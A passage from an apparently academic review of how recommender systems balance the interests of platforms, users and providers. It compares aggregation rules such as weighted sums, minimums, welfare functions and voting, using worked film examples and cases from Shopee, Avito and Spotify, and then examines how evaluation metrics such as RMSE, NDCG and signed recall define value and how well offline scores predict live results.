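| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

If $\pi_i$ is the profit on film i and $w_i$ its worthwhile rentals, the score is

$$S_i = \lambda \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\max}} + (1-\lambda)\frac{w_i}{w_{\max}}$$

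where λ is the weight on profit. With equal weights, film B scores 0.80 and film C 0.69, so B gets the slot. Film C wins once the weight on profit passes about 0.61.

A weighted sum assumes that enough of one good can always make up for a loss of the other, at a fixed rate. Here, equal weights make one worthwhile rental as valuable as 1.48 dollars of profit (0.40 divided by 0.27). Film B ranks first as long as that rate is above 94 cents. Stating the weight as a rate makes it much easier to discuss. Few people could say whether λ should be 0.5 or 0.6, but they can have an opinion about whether a worthwhile rental should count for more than 94 cents of profit.

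The rate depends on the scaling as well as on the weights. Another common method rescales each column so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Equal weights then make a worthwhile rental worth 1.18 dollars, and film C ranks first once the profit weight passes about 0.56. With a profit weight of 0.58, the service would show film B under the first scaling and film C under the second, although its staff might think they had chosen the same balance.

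Scaling by the maximum can also let an unrelated item change the result. Suppose the weight on profit is 0.55, so film B wins, and the service then adds film E, with a profit of 0.05 dollars and 0.40 worthwhile rentals. This raises the maximum for worthwhile rentals, which lowers B's scaled value from 1 to 0.675. Film C now scores 0.66, B 0.63 and E 0.52, so the service switches from B to C.

No scaling is neutral, since each one sets how much a gain for one party counts against a loss for another. Economists call the underlying difficulty the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. We can observe that one person prefers B and another prefers C, but we have no natural unit for comparing how much it matters to each of them. Money could serve as the unit, but it would favour richer people, as consumer surplus does. Burke and colleagues suggest showing experts pairs of outcomes, asking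 which is better overall, and having a model learn the weights their answers imply. Experts can answer such questions, but the result still depends on which experts the platform asks.

### Setting a minimum

A platform can avoid weights by pursuing one party's interest and setting a minimum for the other's. If the service maximises profit but requires at least 0.15 worthwhile rentals per showing, films C and D are excluded and film B ranks first. The requirement costs the service 16 cents per slot, the difference between the profits on C and B.

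Under this rule, the minimum must be met however much the other party loses, and exceeding it earns no credit. A film that yields 0.25 dollars of profit and 0.15 worthwhile rentals per showing would rank above film B, although over 1,000 showings it would earn the service only 10 dollars more and produce 120 fewer worthwhile rentals. Once one party has its minimum, all the remaining benefit goes to the party whose interest the platform maximises.

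The effect of the minimum also depends on whether it applies to every showing or to the average. If the service needs only an average of 0.15, it can show film B about 29% of the time and film C the rest. Its profit is then about 35 cents per slot, so the requirement costs it 5 cents instead of 16. But 71% of users see film C, which falls below the minimum.

### Ruling out waste

Pareto efficiency doesn't require comparing one party's interests with another's. An option is efficient if no other option is better for one party without being worse for another. Film B is better than A and D for both the platform and users, so the service can drop A and D without deciding whose interests matter more. Films B and C are both efficient, so the rule doesn't rank one above the other.

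Requiring efficiency rules out fewer films as the number of parties grows. If the service also counts the large studio's rentals, film A becomes efficient, because no other film is as good for that studio. With hundreds of studios, nearly every film might be efficient, since each is probably the best option for somebody.

Weighted sums cannot select every efficient option. Suppose the service adds film F, with a profit of 0.30 dollars and 0.19 worthwhile rentals. F is an efficient compromise between B and C, but no weights will select it. Any weights that favour profit enough for F to beat B also rank C above F. The rule that requires 0.15 worthwhile rentals does select F. A platform that tries many weights and looks only at the winners could therefore miss reasonable compromises.

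### Welfare functions

A welfare function turns the utilities of all the parties into one number. If $u_k$ is the utility of party k, the three best-known functions are

$$W_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k u_k, \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \prod_k u_k, \qquad W_{\text{worst}} = \min_k u_k$$

The sum gives a gain the same weight whoever receives it. The Nash product, from John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies the utilities, so the same gain counts for more when it goes to a party with low utility. The third function depends only on the utility of the worst-off party. Researchers who study group recommendations call this kind of rule "least misery".

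Suppose one ranking brings two similar studios 90 and 10 rentals, and another brings them 50 and 40. The sum is higher for the first ranking (100 against 90), but the second has the higher Nash product (2,000 against 900) and also ranks higher under the worst-off rule (40 against 10). Because the studios are alike and their utilities are in the same unit, choosing between these functions is fairly clearly a choice about how much weight to give equality.

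Comparing a platform's interests with its users' is harder. For the four films, the Nash product multiplies profit by worthwhile rentals, which gives about 0.065 for film B and 0.040 for film C. An advantage of this rule is that the order of the films doesn't depend on the units. Measuring profit in cents, for example, multiplies every film's score by 100.

The result does depend on the zero point. In Nash's theory, each party's utility is its gain over what it would get if the parties failed to agree. Suppose the service could otherwise fill the slot with an advertisement that earns it 0.22 dollars, and users would find something worthwhile elsewhere 5% of the time. With film B, the service then gains 0.02 and users gain 0.22, for a product of 0.0044. With film C, the service gains 0.18 and users gain 0.05, for a product of 0.0090, so C ranks higher. The service gets a better deal because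 it has a better alternative, which may be realistic as an account of bargaining but is questionable as a standard of fairness.

The worst-off rule picks film B if the service divides each number by its maximum. But if the service measured profit in thousands of dollars and did no scaling, profit would always be the smaller number. The platform would then look like the worst-off party whichever film it showed, so the rule would pick film C, which has the highest profit.

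### Voting and bidding

Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, offers methods that use only each party's order of preference. In a Borda count with four films, each party gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to its last, and tied films split the points for their places equally. The platform ranks C first and B second, with A and D tied for last. The users' ranking, based on worthwhile rentals, is B, A, D, C. In the combined ranking, B comes first with 5 points, followed by C with 3, A with 2.5 and D with 1.5.

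This avoids comparing dollars with evenings, but it discards how strongly each party prefers one option to another. The platform's preference for C over B counts for one point whether the difference in profit is 16 cents or 16 dollars.

| Rule | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.47 | B |
| Weighted sum, 0.7 on profit | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.48 | C |
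| Profit, with at least 0.15 worthwhile rentals | 0.20 | 0.24 | Excluded | Excluded | B |
| Nash product, measured from zero | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.024 | B |
| Worst-off first, scaled by the maximum | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.44 | B |
| Borda count | 2.5 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | B |

Film B wins so often because it is the users' first choice and the platform's second. The results would differ more between rules if no film suited both parties reasonably well.

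The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. If the large studio votes, it ranks film A first, D second, and B and C last together. Films A and B then tie with 5.5 points each. If film D, which nobody ranks first, were not in the catalogue, film B would win by 3.5 points to 3. A provider can therefore improve its chances under a Borda count by listing extra films. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, when there are at least three options, every method based only on rankings must break at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that an extra option should not change the order of the others.

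*Recommending With, Not For* (2025) raises the related question of who should have a vote. Its stakeholders include the people an item is about, such as the community in a news story. These people may have no account on the platform and no way to express a preference.

Some recommenders use voting. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (2024) describes one, SCRUF-D, in which each fairness concern has its own software agent. When a user arrives, each agent calculates how well it matches that user and how fair the system has been so far. A lottery based on these results decides which agents take part. The chosen agents rank the items, and a voting rule combines their rankings with that of an ordinary recommender. A recently neglected concern can thus get more influence, so no single list has to satisfy everyone.

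*Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) summarises this work as finding that fairness and accuracy conflict, and that different voting rules balance them differently. The paper doesn't use SCRUF-D in its own experiments, partly because each concern would need its own utility function, designed and adjusted separately for each of four datasets. Designers still have to define the parties' utilities, even though voting removes the need to compare them.

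Burke proposes a market instead. Providers get a budget in an artificial currency and bid for places in users' lists, and half the currency goes to a group of providers the platform wants to protect. With 18,000 credits, 10 protected providers and 90 others, each protected provider would get 900 credits and each of the others 100. The platform can learn from the bids which users a provider cares about most, which it might not otherwise know. The platform still decides who belongs to the protected group and how large its share should be.

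### Shopee's score

Commercial platforms rarely publish how they combine interests, but two papers from 2026 do. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OneRank*, give the score that Shopee, a marketplace in Southeast Asia and Latin America, uses to rank products:

$$s = a \, p_{\text{click}} \, p_{\text{buy}} \, \text{price} + b \, p_{\text{click}} \, \text{eCPM} + c \, \text{relevance}$$

Here $p_{\text{click}}$ is the predicted chance of a click, and $p_{\text{buy}}$ is the predicted chance that a click leads to a purchase. The first term is expected gross merchandise value. The second represents advertising revenue (eCPM is a standard measure of what an advertisement earns), and the third how well the product fits what the shopper is looking for. Shopee tunes a, b and c to balance user experience against business goals, but the paper doesn't give their values.

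These terms are hard to match to parties. Shoppers pay the money in the first term, sellers receive most of it, and the platform takes a share. Counting the price can favour expensive items that fewer people buy, as on Alibaba's travel site, and a higher price leaves the buyer with less consumer surplus, other things being equal. The second term benefits the platform and perhaps its advertisers. Only the third term is specifically for users, and it measures relevance, which is at best a proxy for their welfare.

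Shopee tested a new prediction model on 10% of its traffic for a week in January 2026. Gross merchandise value per user rose by 1.01% and advertising revenue per user by 0.81%, both of which Tang and colleagues list under "Platform Benefits". The share of searches with results judged irrelevant, which they list under "User Experience", fell by 2.29%. They report no results specifically for sellers.

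This is evidence that interests don't always conflict, since a better forecast can find products that earn more and also suit shoppers better. But the test compared two prediction models, so it can't show whether Shopee's weights are good for shoppers. Once the forecasts are as good as they can be, raising a or b will usually reduce relevance.

### A classifieds site with seven constraints

Avito, a Russian classifieds site, uses minimums instead of weights. Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Feasible*, explain that weighted sums are sensitive to the weights and that Pareto methods give many solutions. Their system takes the site's existing search results and reorders them to earn more from sellers who pay for promotion:

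$$\max \sum_j \gamma_j \, r_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \gamma_j \, f_{m,j} \ge F_m^* \;\text{ for every measure } m$$

Here $r_j$ is the expected revenue from the item in position j, and $f_{m,j}$ is that item's contribution to measure m. The factor $\gamma_j$ is $0.97^j$, so each position counts 3% less than the one above. $F_m^*$ is the value of measure m under the existing ranking.

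Of the seven constraints, two concern relevance and a third repeats one of them for the top five results. The other four cover fraud, sellers with a low reputation, private sellers, and promotions that sellers have paid for in advance. The constraints on relevance, fraud and low-reputation sellers mainly protect users. The constraint on private sellers may protect small providers, and the one on promotions protects the sellers who paid for them, as well as Avito's reputation with those sellers.

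Abdollahpouri and colleagues warned in their 2020 survey that constraint methods become exponentially harder as constraints are added. Avito avoids this difficulty by accepting an order that may not be the best. Finding the best order for 50 items took more than half a second on average, and the site allows only 0.05 seconds. Its new method repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, either to raise revenue when all the constraints hold or to repair a constraint that fails. In tests on recorded searches, 750 of these steps raised revenue by 2.6%, compared with 4.1% for the best possible order. In a 14-day live test on about 56 million searches, revenue rose by 2.0%.

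Using the existing ranking as the minimum should leave nobody worse off by the site's own measures. But if that ranking already puts the platform ahead of users, the constraints preserve that advantage. The platform also gets all of the measured gain. Shirokovskikh and colleagues could have used the same method, with equal mathematical justification, to maximise relevance while keeping revenue at its current level.

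### Open balancing or a convenient excuse?

Defenders of multi-stakeholder design point out that platforms already weigh several interests. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that commercial recommenders often use separate "business rules" to insert profitable or discounted products into a personalised list. Burke and colleagues call balancing interests standard practice, although companies are reluctant to talk about it and label their lists "Recommended for you". If platforms will do this anyway, it seems better to publish the interests so that others can measure and criticise them. For example, because Shopee's formula was published, we can ask why it has no separate term for sellers.

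Spotify, for example, discloses that commercial considerations may influence its recommendations. On the same page, updated in March 2026, it says that listener satisfaction comes first. Its main example of a commercial influence is Discovery Mode, in which an artist or label marks a song as a priority and Spotify's system becomes more likely to recommend it in personalised listening sessions. Spotify takes a commission on the song's streams wherever the programme operates. It says it recommends only songs that listeners are very likely to enjoy, and that it takes account of listeners who don't engage with them. In effect, Spotify sets a minimum for relevance and gives a bonus to songs that earn it a commission.

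Such an arrangement could help listeners hear songs they like, artists reach new people and Spotify earn more. But artists' participation doesn't prove that they benefit. If the commission were 30% (an invented figure), an artist would need about 43% more streams in those parts of the service to earn the same as before. If most artists joined, the bonuses would largely cancel out and the artists would still pay the commission. An artist might then stay in the programme only to avoid falling behind.

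Critics object that the term "multi-stakeholder" can make putting the platform first sound fair. The platform is one of the parties, and it also chooses the measures and sets the weights. Burke's account partly supports the critics, since Burke holds that the system should ultimately maximise its owner's utility. Burke counts legal compliance and an organisation's social mission as part of that utility, so this needn't mean maximising profit alone. But an owner who cares only about profit could follow the same procedure and also call the result "multi-stakeholder".

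Whoever runs the system has to set the weights, and even a ranking for users alone would depend on the platform's choices, such as what counts as relevance. Defenders can point this out, but it doesn't answer the complaint about incentives, because a platform clearly has a stake in how much its own profit counts, while it may have none in the choice between two measures of relevance.

How the list is described to users is a separate problem. In November 2025 a subscriber sued Spotify over its promises of playlists "made just for you". The complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), alleges that Discovery Mode is a modern form of payola, the secret payments that record companies once made to radio presenters. It also argues that Spotify's disclosure is hard to find, comes after people subscribe, and doesn't reveal which songs are promoted.

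No court has ruled on that argument. In the 2026 *Capolongo v Spotify Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Judge Koeltl sent the dispute to private arbitration because of Spotify's terms of use. He also dismissed the claims on behalf of other subscribers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit*. The allegations remain unproven, but the point about disclosure is persuasive whatever happens to the case, because users can't learn from a general warning when to be cautious.

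Marking individual items as "sponsored" is the usual remedy, and it would work for Discovery Mode, where the system knows which songs carry the bonus. Abdollahpouri and colleagues explain that labels work less well when a ranking combines every party's interests, because each item's place then depends partly on the interests of someone other than the user. The platform would have to label everything or nothing. It could instead publish how far the ranking departs from one made for users alone. The film service, for example, would state that showing film C instead of film B produces 170 fewer worthwhile rentals per 1,000 showings. Users would then know the size of the departure, though some might object to it, as the survey expects some to do when they learn that a platform has played down their preferences.

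### Giving the user an agent

Some researchers propose moving the ranking from the platform to a software agent that works for the user. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that platforms' pursuit of advertising revenue, retention and sales conflicts with what users need, and proposes agents that put the user's utility ahead of the platform's profit. *Position* (2026) proposes a personal agent that gathers information from many sources, decides how much about the user to reveal to each, and makes the recommendation itself. In tests on difficult restaurant recommendations from the review site Yelp, choosing sources carefully and limiting what the agent disclosed gave the best overall balance of usefulness, traceability, privacy and cost.

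This would address the conflict of interest more directly than any disclosure could, because a platform that doesn't control the final ranking can't quietly raise the weight on its own profit. The platform could still withhold items from the agent or charge for access. The company that runs the agent also needs income, and if it takes commissions from restaurants, it will have the same conflict of interest.

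*Breaking User-Centric Agency* (2026) argues that agents should represent items and the platform as well as users. In its system, TriRec, a user's agent first scores items for relevance. The platform then re-ranks them to balance relevance, the benefit to items and fairness over time, tracking how much exposure each item has had. The concern behind this is reasonable, because if every agent sends its user to the best-known restaurant that fits, new restaurants may close before anyone discovers them, and users will eventually have less choice.

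TriRec bases its measure of an item's benefit on the predicted chance of a click, which it estimates from how similar the descriptions of the user and the item are. This makes benefit close to another measure of relevance, and it leaves out what a sale earns the provider. Giving each party an agent or a term in the formula doesn't guarantee that it represents what the party wants.

People who put users first and people who put profit first may disagree less than it seems. Someone who puts users first can accept that a service has to cover its costs and ask it to maximise worthwhile rentals subject to a minimum profit. If the film service needs 20 cents per slot, this rule picks film B. If it says it needs 30 cents, only film C qualifies, which is also the film that the profit-first rule picks. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much profit a platform needs, and outsiders usually have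 to rely on the platform's own figure.

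## How do definitions of value shape evaluation metrics?

A platform or researcher who has decided whom a recommender should benefit still needs a metric to compare how well different versions do this. Two metrics can rank the same systems in opposite orders using the same records, so the choice of metric can determine which system is judged better. Most metrics in the research measure relevance, but researchers have adapted some of them to measure money or dislike.

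### What the accuracy metrics count as good

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the traditional measure of how well a system predicts ratings. Researchers hide some of the ratings people gave, ask the system to predict them, and calculate

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (\hat{r}_n - r_n)^2}$$

where N is the number of hidden ratings, $r_n$ is a hidden rating and $\hat{r}_n$ is the prediction. A lower number is better. Suppose a user gave three films 5, 4 and 2 stars. If a system predicts 4.4, 4.5 and 2.0, its RMSE is 0.45, but it would recommend the four-star film ahead of the five-star one. A system that predicts 4, 3 and 1 has a much worse RMSE of 1.00, yet it puts all three films in the right order. RMSE also gives an error on a film nobody would recommend the same weight as an error at the top of the list.

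*We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) returns to an objection that Xavier Amatriain raised in 2011. Star ratings show the order in which someone ranks films, but RMSE also treats the steps between stars as equal, and the step from one star to two may not mean as much to that person as the step from four to five.

Most researchers now score the recommended list instead. Let $P_u$ be the hidden items that user u liked or chose, and $L_K$ the system's top K items for that user. Then

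$$\text{Precision@}K = \frac{|P_u \cap L_K|}{K}, \qquad \text{Recall@}K = \frac{|P_u \cap L_K|}{|P_u|}$$

Precision is the share of the list that the user chose, and recall is the share of the user's choices that the list contains. Neither depends on the order of the list. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives more credit to hits near the top:

$$\text{DCG@}K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{rel}_k}{\log_2(k+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@}K = \frac{\text{DCG@}K}{\text{best possible DCG@}K}$$

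In the simplest version, $\text{rel}_k$ is 1 if the user chose the item in place k and 0 if not. Suppose a user rented four films and a list of five recommendations contains two of them. Precision is 0.4 and recall is 0.5 wherever the two films appear in the list. NDCG is 0.56 if they are in places 1 and 4, but 0.32 if they are in places 4 and 5.

Under all of these metrics, a recommendation is good if it matches something the user did anyway. Said and colleagues object that this tests whether a model can find items people already found, whereas a recommender is meant to help them find better ones, or find them with less effort. Each hit also counts the same, no matter how much the user valued the film.

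### Weighting hits by money

A platform that cares about sales can give larger purchases more weight. In the test set for Tencent's *UniVA*, each case is one purchase, and the ordinary hit rate is the share of cases in which the purchased item is among the system's top K candidates. The weighted version is

$$\text{ValueHR@}K = \frac{\sum_{t} g_t \, \mathbf{1}(i_t \in L_t)}{\sum_{t} g_t}$$

where $i_t$ is the item bought in case t, $g_t$ is its gross merchandise value (GMV), and $L_t$ is the list of K candidates.

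Suppose a user buys four items priced at 5, 5, 10 and 80. One model finds the three cheap items and another finds only the expensive one. The table gives their scores under four ways of weighting a hit.

| Weight on each purchase | Model that finds the items at 5, 5 and 10 | Model that finds only the item at 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal (ordinary hit rate) | 75% | 25% |
| Price (GMV-weighted hit rate) | 20% | 80% |
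| Logarithm of 1 + price | 58% | 42% |
| Platform's commission, if it is 30% on the cheap items and 5% on the expensive one | 60% | 40% |

The logarithm comes from a second metric in *UniVA*, a weighted NDCG. The table simplifies this metric by assuming that every item a model finds is in first place. With the logarithm, the 80 purchase counts about two and a half times as much as a 5 purchase, instead of 16 times, and the first model wins again. The paper's two "value" metrics can therefore rank the same models differently. The commission rates are invented, but they show that a model can win on GMV and still earn the platform less.

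### Counting dislikes

The usual accuracy metrics give no credit for an item the user disliked, but they don't subtract anything either. A disliked item scores zero, exactly like an item the user never saw. Kim, Hwang and Park (2026), in *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, propose "signed" metrics that count a liked item as +1, an unseen item as 0 and a disliked item as −γ. Signed recall, for instance, is

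$$\text{SRecall@}K = \frac{|P_u \cap L_K| - \gamma \, |N_u \cap L_K|}{|P_u|}$$

where $N_u$ is the set of hidden items the user disliked. If γ is 0, this is ordinary recall.

Suppose a user liked four of the hidden films. One list contains three of them and two films the user disliked, while a second contains two liked films and no disliked ones. Ordinary recall is 0.75 for the first list and 0.50 for the second. With γ at 1, each disliked film cancels out a liked one, so the scores are 0.25 and 0.50. The lists tie when γ is 0.5, so anyone who prefers the first list is judging that a disliked film does less than half as much harm as a liked film does good.

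Kim and colleagues set γ to 1 by default. They suggest a higher value for news feeds and advertising, where a bad experience does more harm, and a lower one for services meant to help people explore. These choices are judgments about welfare that can't be derived from the data. Subtracting disappointed renters from satisfied ones, as in the four-film example, sets γ to 1. If γ were below two thirds, showing film A would be better than leaving the slot empty.

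The researchers also tested six recommenders designed to learn from dislikes as well as likes. One of them, SIGformer, had the best NDCG on all five datasets. But on three of them, which hold ratings from Amazon and the review site Epinions, it placed a liked item above a disliked one only 46% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The figure was 54% on a fourth dataset and 89% on the fifth. A system can get a high NDCG by predicting what people will choose, even though they turn out to dislike many of the things they choose.

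Signed metrics still depend on which dislikes people recorded. If nobody rated a dreadful film because nobody finished it, the film counts as unseen.

### Asking people

Some effects of recommendations don't appear in logs. According to Burke and colleagues, for example, only a survey or another kind of user study can measure users' opinions of a list. In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, Jannach and Bauer (2020) suggest asking people whether they found the recommendations helpful, whether they would use a similar system again, and what they would pay for it.

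Users' judgments of recommendations can differ from accuracy scores. Jannach and Jugovac describe a user study in which precision and recall partly matched the quality users perceived, but users found one algorithm that did very badly offline as acceptable as the others. In another study, users found the recommendations from methods with a good RMSE obscure.

Researchers also need a rule for turning questionnaire answers into a number. Averaging answers on a five-point scale assumes that the steps between points are equal, as RMSE does. Reporting the share of people who chose 4 or 5 avoids this assumption but counts a lukewarm answer the same as an angry one.

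The table gives one possible metric for each of the six conceptions of value.

| Conception | Example of a metric | What raises the score | What the number leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Recall or NDCG | Listing more of what the user chose | Whether the user would have found it anyway |
| Money | GMV-weighted hit rate | Finding expensive purchases | The platform's share of the price, and its costs |
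| Engagement | Time played divided by a video's length | Showing videos that people watch to the end | Whether the time was well spent |
| Welfare | Share of users who call a recommendation helpful | Suggestions that people value on reflection | How much it helped, and whether they are right |
| Provider benefit | New listeners as a share of an artist's audience | Reaching people who finish the song | What the artist earns from them |
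| Wider values | Gap between groups in qualified candidates' chances of being contacted | Narrowing the gap | Whether the test of who is qualified is fair |

### How well do offline scores predict live results?

The Netflix Prize is the best-known case against optimizing for accuracy. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to the first team that could cut the RMSE of its rating predictions by 10%, and a team won in 2009. Netflix never deployed the winning method. According to Jannach and Jugovac, it wasn't clear that the gain in accuracy would bring in enough business to justify the engineering work. The case shows that Netflix could not tell from the RMSE what the improvement was worth. Some people go too far and cite it as proof that accuracy is worthless.

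Netflix researchers later wrote that they had not found offline experiments "as highly predictive of A/B test outcomes as we would like". Jannach and Jugovac looked for studies that compared offline accuracy with live tests or user studies. They cite eight in which the most accurate model did not perform best with real people, and three in which offline results were good predictors. These are old studies of very different systems, so the ratio doesn't mean much, but the studies cast doubt on the habit of treating a small gain in accuracy as progress.

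The results for *UniVA* also raise doubts about hit rates as a guide to sales. The full system improved the hit rate by 37% over the baseline in offline tests and raised GMV by 1.5% in a five-day live test in March 2026. These percentages measure different things, so the gap between them is not itself a reason for doubt. But enlarging the model apparently improved the hit rate more, and sales less, than adding bids and other commercial details to the codes that identify advertisements. Offline, adding the commercial details raised the hit rate by 5.8%, and enlarging the model then brought the total gain to 18.4%. In the live test, enlarging the model raised the GMV gain only from 0.22% to 0.36%, and adding the commercial details then raised it to 1.03%. The comparison is imperfect because Tencent made the changes in a different order in each test and the training methods also differed.

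Offline metrics can predict live results when researchers choose metrics that match the result they want to predict. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) describe an experiment at the German online shop OTTO. They built a single model that could be adjusted to favour predicting clicks or orders, and randomly assigned visitors to five settings. Over two weeks in 2024, the groups saw about 26.5 million recommendations. A setting with 1% higher recall on recorded clicks produced about 0.9% more clicks from live visitors, but the share of clicks that ended in a purchase fell by 0.2%.

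So recall predicted clicks well, but higher recall went with lower conversion. Wilm and Normann then multiplied recall by what they call order density, the share of clicked items in the model's top 20 that users went on to order. The result predicted units sold. This is the best evidence here that offline testing can be useful to a business, though the five settings were all versions of one model, and the match might be looser between models that work in different ways. Predicting units sold is also not the same as predicting profit.

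### Checking the metrics against fuller data

Part of the trouble is that a typical user has rated only a tiny fraction of the catalogue. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) asked whether the standard test would at least rank the same systems highest as a test with much fuller data.

Researchers trained 45 recommendation models in many configurations and ranked them twice. The first ranking used ordinary records, and the second used two unusual datasets. In one, 51 users of the film site MovieLens said how interested they were in watching films drawn from several algorithms' suggestions. In the other, KuaiRec, 1,411 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou had been shown nearly all of the same 3,327 videos.

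The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of all model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means a complete reversal.

For MovieLens, the researchers focused on whether a model's top ten included films that users were very interested in watching. The highest τ between a standard test's ranking of models and the ranking by users' stated interest was 0.29, which means the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs (ignoring ties). The model that was best by stated interest came 40th in that standard test. For KuaiRec, every version of the standard test had a negative τ with the ranking from the fuller data. It was often around −0.5, which means the two rankings agreed on only about a quarter of pairs.

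The KuaiRec result may reflect the design of the test as much as the metrics. Some of the models were designed for star ratings, but the researchers gave them the fraction of each video that people had watched. The records also had no usable time order, so the researchers couldn't train the models on earlier records and test them on later ones, as they did for MovieLens. And 51 film fans are a small sample. But the MovieLens result doesn't have the first two problems, and 65% agreement is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

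Even the fuller data only shows what people wanted to watch or did watch. Neither ranking measures whether they were glad afterwards that they watched it.

### Measuring what is easy to measure

Jannach and Bauer argue that the field has fallen for the McNamara fallacy, the mistake of basing decisions only on numbers, and on whichever numbers are easiest to get. The fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who is said to have relied too heavily on such measures during the Vietnam War. Jannach and Bauer criticize a leaderboard culture in which researchers aim only to beat other algorithms by a few percent, usually without any theory of why the new one should be better.

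Of 117 recommender papers at two leading AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, more than 92% relied entirely on offline experiments. At RecSys, which explicitly invites research with users, almost three in four papers did.

More recent counts cover narrower topics but are similar. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) surveys methods that make a list match the mix of a user's past interests, such as two comedies for every thriller. Of the studies it covers, 88% used offline evaluation, 8% ran user studies and one reported a live experiment. *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems* (2026) reviews 92 publications on tools that suggest code to programmers, 70% of which used offline evaluation. Said and colleagues cite a review of papers specifically about evaluation, 32% of which used a single metric. None of these figures is exactly the share of papers that measure only offline accuracy, since an offline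 test can also measure variety or novelty.

Jannach and Bauer report that researchers readily admit the problem in conversation, but say that they would need a real system or that user studies are difficult. A standard offline test is also easier to publish because reviewers rarely question it, while anyone who designs a new kind of study has to defend every choice. Reviewers have objected that research on users by Said and colleagues didn't show an improved algorithm.

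The preference for measurable values may be just as strong outside universities. KInIT's *Project HERMES* describes workshops in which a Slovak research institute asked several groups which values a recommender should serve. Developers tended to favour those they could turn into metrics, such as accuracy and transparency.

### The case for offline accuracy

Offline tests have practical advantages. Anyone with a laptop and a public dataset can run one, other researchers can repeat it, and the same test works for films, shoes or news. Companies also use offline tests to decide which ideas to test live. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes this process as a funnel. A metric can be useful for filtering out bad ideas even if it is poor at ranking the ones that remain.

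If journals accepted only results from live platforms, research would be limited to the companies that own them, a problem critics tend to overlook. These companies' reports are hard to check. Jannach and Bauer note that companies often give little information about what they compared the new system with, and almost never report statistical significance. Researchers may therefore learn more from a repeatable test, even a mediocre one, than from a good test that nobody can repeat.

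That defence depends on comparable tests, and the tests are less comparable than they look. Said and colleagues report that popular software packages can give significantly different results for the same algorithm, even with matching settings and for very simple algorithms. Most studies report a single run, although changing the random starting point can alter the result. The variation from such details is sometimes larger than the improvement a paper reports. Bekavac and Mayer cite a study of neural recommenders from prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. The researchers managed to reproduce 12 of them, and simple older methods beat 11 of those 12.

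So the funnel argument holds for a company that will run a live test next, but it is much weaker for a paper that relies on offline results alone to conclude that its method is better.

Researchers are trying to fill the gap between the two. Said and colleagues point to shared platforms such as POPROX, where academics can test news recommenders on real readers. Others simulate the readers. *AlignUSER* (2026) uses language models to imitate users and compares the results with 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform. Its simulated users tracked the real outcomes better than the other simulators tested. But the outcome was the average number of pages people visited, so even a perfect simulator of this kind would reproduce a live engagement metric and its problems.

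### Working from stakeholders to metrics

Burke and colleagues propose starting from the other end. Their procedure for evaluating an existing recommender has four stages:

1. **Identify the stakeholders.** The platform's staff usually know who the users and providers are, and its lawyers may know which regulators matter. Interviews with users and providers then turn up people further away from the system.
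2. **Articulate their values.** Evaluators ask each group what matters to it, through interviews, surveys or workshops, and turn the answers into concrete goals. They can stop recruiting when new participants no longer raise anything new.
3. **Turn the values into metrics.** Members of each group then check the metrics, to see whether the numbers reflect their goals and separate good results from bad ones.
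4. **Combine the metrics, if needed.** Sometimes a set of separate scores is enough. If the platform has to pick one system, it needs an aggregation rule such as a weighted sum or a minimum.

Evaluators may have to go back. A teacher interviewed at the second stage might mention a group that everyone forgot at the first.

One of the paper's hypothetical cases is a system that suggests study materials to secondary-school pupils, who are the users. Teachers are the providers because they write or select the materials, and the makers of outside videos and textbooks are upstream of them. Parents are downstream, and the school's management is a third party that wants the suggestions to follow the curriculum.

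The evaluators then focus on one group, the pupils, and one goal, passing the course. For each pupil, they divide the number of accepted recommendations by the total number of interactions with the platform. At the end of the term, they calculate the correlation between this share and the final grade. A teacher could also use this correlation to judge whether the materials are good enough, but it is available only once a term, and a teacher may want an answer every week.

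The metric is closer to what pupils want than a count of clicks would be, but it has a serious weakness, which is that diligence could explain both how much pupils use the recommendations and how well they score. Suppose accepted recommendations make up 60% of diligent pupils' activity on the platform and 20% of other pupils', and that the diligent pupils average 80 marks and the others 60. The correlation would be strong even if the recommendations taught nobody anything. Giving the recommender to some randomly chosen classes and not to others would be a much better test. The paper also concedes that a grade may miss part of what a pupil has understood.

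Its hiring case has a similar difficulty. Recruiters are the users, job seekers are the providers, and the government wants to prevent discrimination. The metric is

$$P(\text{contacted} \mid \text{qualified, not male}) - P(\text{contacted} \mid \text{qualified, male})$$

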